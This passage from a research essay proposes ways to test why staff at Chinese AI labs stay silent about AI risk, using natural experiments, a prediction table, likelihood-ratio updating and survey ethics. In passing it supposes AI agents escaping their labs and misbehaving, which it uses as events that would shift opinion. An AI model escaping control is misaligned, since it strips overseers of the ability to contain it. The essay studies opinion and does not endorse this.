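A sudden event can change one condition while the people stay the same. Jiang and Yang found such a case by luck. In late September 2006, the central leadership dismissed Shanghai's popular party secretary, Chen Liangyu, for corruption while interviewers for a national survey were working in the city. They had already interviewed 119 residents and interviewed another 281 afterwards. Residents interviewed after the purge were more likely to agree that following the government can never be wrong. They were also less happy and more cynical about the legal system, but their views on how corrupt officials were hardly differed from those of residents interviewed before it.

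Jiang and Yang attributed the first change to what people felt they had to say and the second to what they believed. They used other provinces to check that nothing else had shifted opinion across the country. Between two later surveys, a year apart, reported trust in the central government fell sharply in Shanghai as the political atmosphere relaxed. The same people can therefore look loyal or disaffected depending on when they are surveyed, so anyone who studies the labs after an event should measure opinion within weeks and again a year later.

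Four events could similarly help separate the explanations in the case of AI. The next table sets out what should happen to public warnings by lab staff in the six months after each event. Researchers would have to fix such predictions, and the rules for counting a warning, before the event, because afterwards a supporter of any explanation could interpret the result to fit it.

| Event | Political risk | Careers and norms | Low concern | National goals and distrust | Other channels |
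|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incident at a Chinese lab | Little change | Little change beyond technical reports | Clear rise | Slight rise, in patriotic terms | Little change; more private reports |
| A Chinese model reaches the American frontier | No change, or more caution | Little change | Rise, first among people who train agents | Some rise, since slowing down no longer means staying behind | Little change |
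| New legal protection against employers | Little change | Career fear: rise. Role norm: no change | No change | No change | More official reports, few public ones |
| Visible punishment of a critic | Less talk of AI risk in general | Career fear: less criticism of employers, if an employer did it | Little change | Little change | Shift from written to spoken warnings |

The last row is hard to test because the number of public warnings is already zero and can't fall. A researcher would need to track something people at the labs do now, such as posting about agents misbehaving, and see whether it became rarer. Legal protection is the cleanest of the four tests for career fear because it doesn't change the models, the rivalry with America or people's beliefs about AI. The result would still be ambiguous if staff doubted that the courts would enforce the protection.

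An incident is harder to interpret, because it can change both how much people worry and what officials are willing to hear in the same week. AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026) described such a shift in official attention in September. If engineers then spoke up, it might be because they were more frightened or because they now thought the subject was safe to discuss. Comparing the six labs would help, because official permission would reach all of them at once, while fear should be greatest at the lab where the agent escaped.

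Incidents in America allow another comparison, because staff in both countries read about them. Kevin Xu told AFP that there were "more similarities than differences" between the two countries on AI safety issues. If so, an American AI agent's escape should worry engineers in Hangzhou and San Francisco about equally, and a difference in what they say publicly would point to barriers to speaking. A private survey would first have to confirm that they were equally worried.

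Cowhig (2026) translates a *Global Times* report on the Anthropic researchers' warnings that Guangming Online carried on the morning of 10 September, two days after Jacob Coxon's post. Any baseline for Chinese opinion before the American dissent has to end by that morning. DeepSeek's risk policy of 3 December gives a start date for testing the explanation based on other channels. If worried staff had lacked only a procedure, the new committee should soon delay or restrict a release. The first evidence would be a model that came out late or without its weights, with safety as the stated reason.

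### Updating by likelihood ratio

How far a result should move opinion depends on how much more probable it is under one explanation than under another. Suppose that within a year of a Chinese model reaching the American frontier, a named employee publicly says they worry about loss of control (the second event in the table). Suppose the probability of this was 0.6 if low concern caused the earlier silence and 0.2 if political risk did. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, so someone who started with even odds between the two should now put 75 percent on low concern and 25 percent on political risk.

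Those probabilities are invented, and the answer is sensitive to them. If the observation had a probability of 0.4 under political risk, because one brave person is enough to produce it, the odds would move only to 1.5 to 1. A second employee who spoke a week later would provide weaker evidence than the first, because people tend to follow the first speaker. Once the first statement had appeared, the second might have a probability of 0.9 under low concern and 0.8 under political risk, which would move the odds from 3 to 1 to about 3.4 to 1.

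The calculation also assumes that exactly one explanation is true. Suppose instead that three possibilities are equally likely: low concern alone, political risk alone, or both together. If both operate, a public warning is less likely than under either alone, say 0.15. After the observation, low concern alone has a probability of 63 percent, political risk alone 21 percent, and both 16 percent. Political risk then has a 37 percent chance of playing some part, compared with 25 percent in the simpler calculation, and low concern has a 79 percent chance. These two chances add up to more than 100 percent because both include the case where the explanations operate together.

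Even with perfect information, there may be no single correct figure for the share of the silence each cause produces. In a hypothetical case, the Chinese labs would have had eight dissenters under American conditions, but lower concern halves the number and greater fear divides it by four, leaving one. Removing only the fear would result in four dissenters, so fear seems to have prevented three. If concern had first risen to the American level, removing the fear would raise the number from two to eight, and fear would seem to have prevented six. Both answers are correct. A safer measure is the factor by which dissent would increase without a given cause, which here is four for fear and two for low concern, whichever is removed first. This only works if the causes are independent, which they may not be. For example, fear can stop colleagues from discussing a danger, which makes them worry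 about it less.

### Risks to the people surveyed

Most of these tests would put people at risk, including the researchers. According to the journal American Affairs, Yang Guansan, a pioneer of opinion polling in China, went to prison after the 1989 protests and was not released until 1991. Investigators had found one of his survey reports on the desk of Zhao Ziyang, the ousted party leader, and Yang was found guilty of instigating unrest. A poll about AI is much less provocative, but a Chinese co-author would bear most of any risk because a foreign one could go home.

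A list experiment hides individual answers, but respondents could still be exposed in other ways. In a team of eight, an age and a job title can identify a person. A questionnaire found on a company laptop would show that someone took part in a foreign survey about an employer's recklessness. Chinese rules in force since 2004 require foreign-sponsored surveys to go through a licensed domestic agency, and social surveys also need official approval. Officials would therefore see the questions in advance unless the researchers broke the rules, which would be an offence and add to the respondents' risk.

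Published survey results can harm employees who never took part. If a survey reported that 40 percent of staff at a named lab thought their company reckless, managers might try to identify them, and would also suspect colleagues who had refused to take part. Publishing only pooled figures for several labs would reduce this danger, but it would rule out the most useful comparisons, which are between labs. Researchers could also protect respondents by leaving out questions about team, age and home town, though this would make the data less useful.

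Informed consent requires researchers to tell respondents who is paying for the survey, where the data will go and what could happen if the data leaked. The more clearly they explain this, the fewer people will take part and the more cautious those people will be, which would bias the survey towards understating concern about safety. Researchers should accept that bias rather than collect frank answers from people who do not understand the risk.

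Although the signatories' names are public, studying them would produce a list of Chinese-born staff at American labs sorted by whether they had signed a political letter. Officials in Beijing could use that list to find relatives, and officials in Washington could use it to question loyalties. Surnames are also a poor guide to where people grew up, so the researcher could work from education histories that people have posted themselves. To protect the staff, the researcher could publish only totals for each company and destroy the list.

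Some tests need no respondents and would expose hardly anyone. Researchers could count advertised safety jobs, archive technical posts before platforms remove them, and log whether DeepSeek's committee ever delays a release. These methods can test the explanations based on norms and on other channels. They can't measure private worry, so distinguishing low concern from political risk will probably depend on former staff who, once they are safe, volunteer accounts of what their colleagues used to say.
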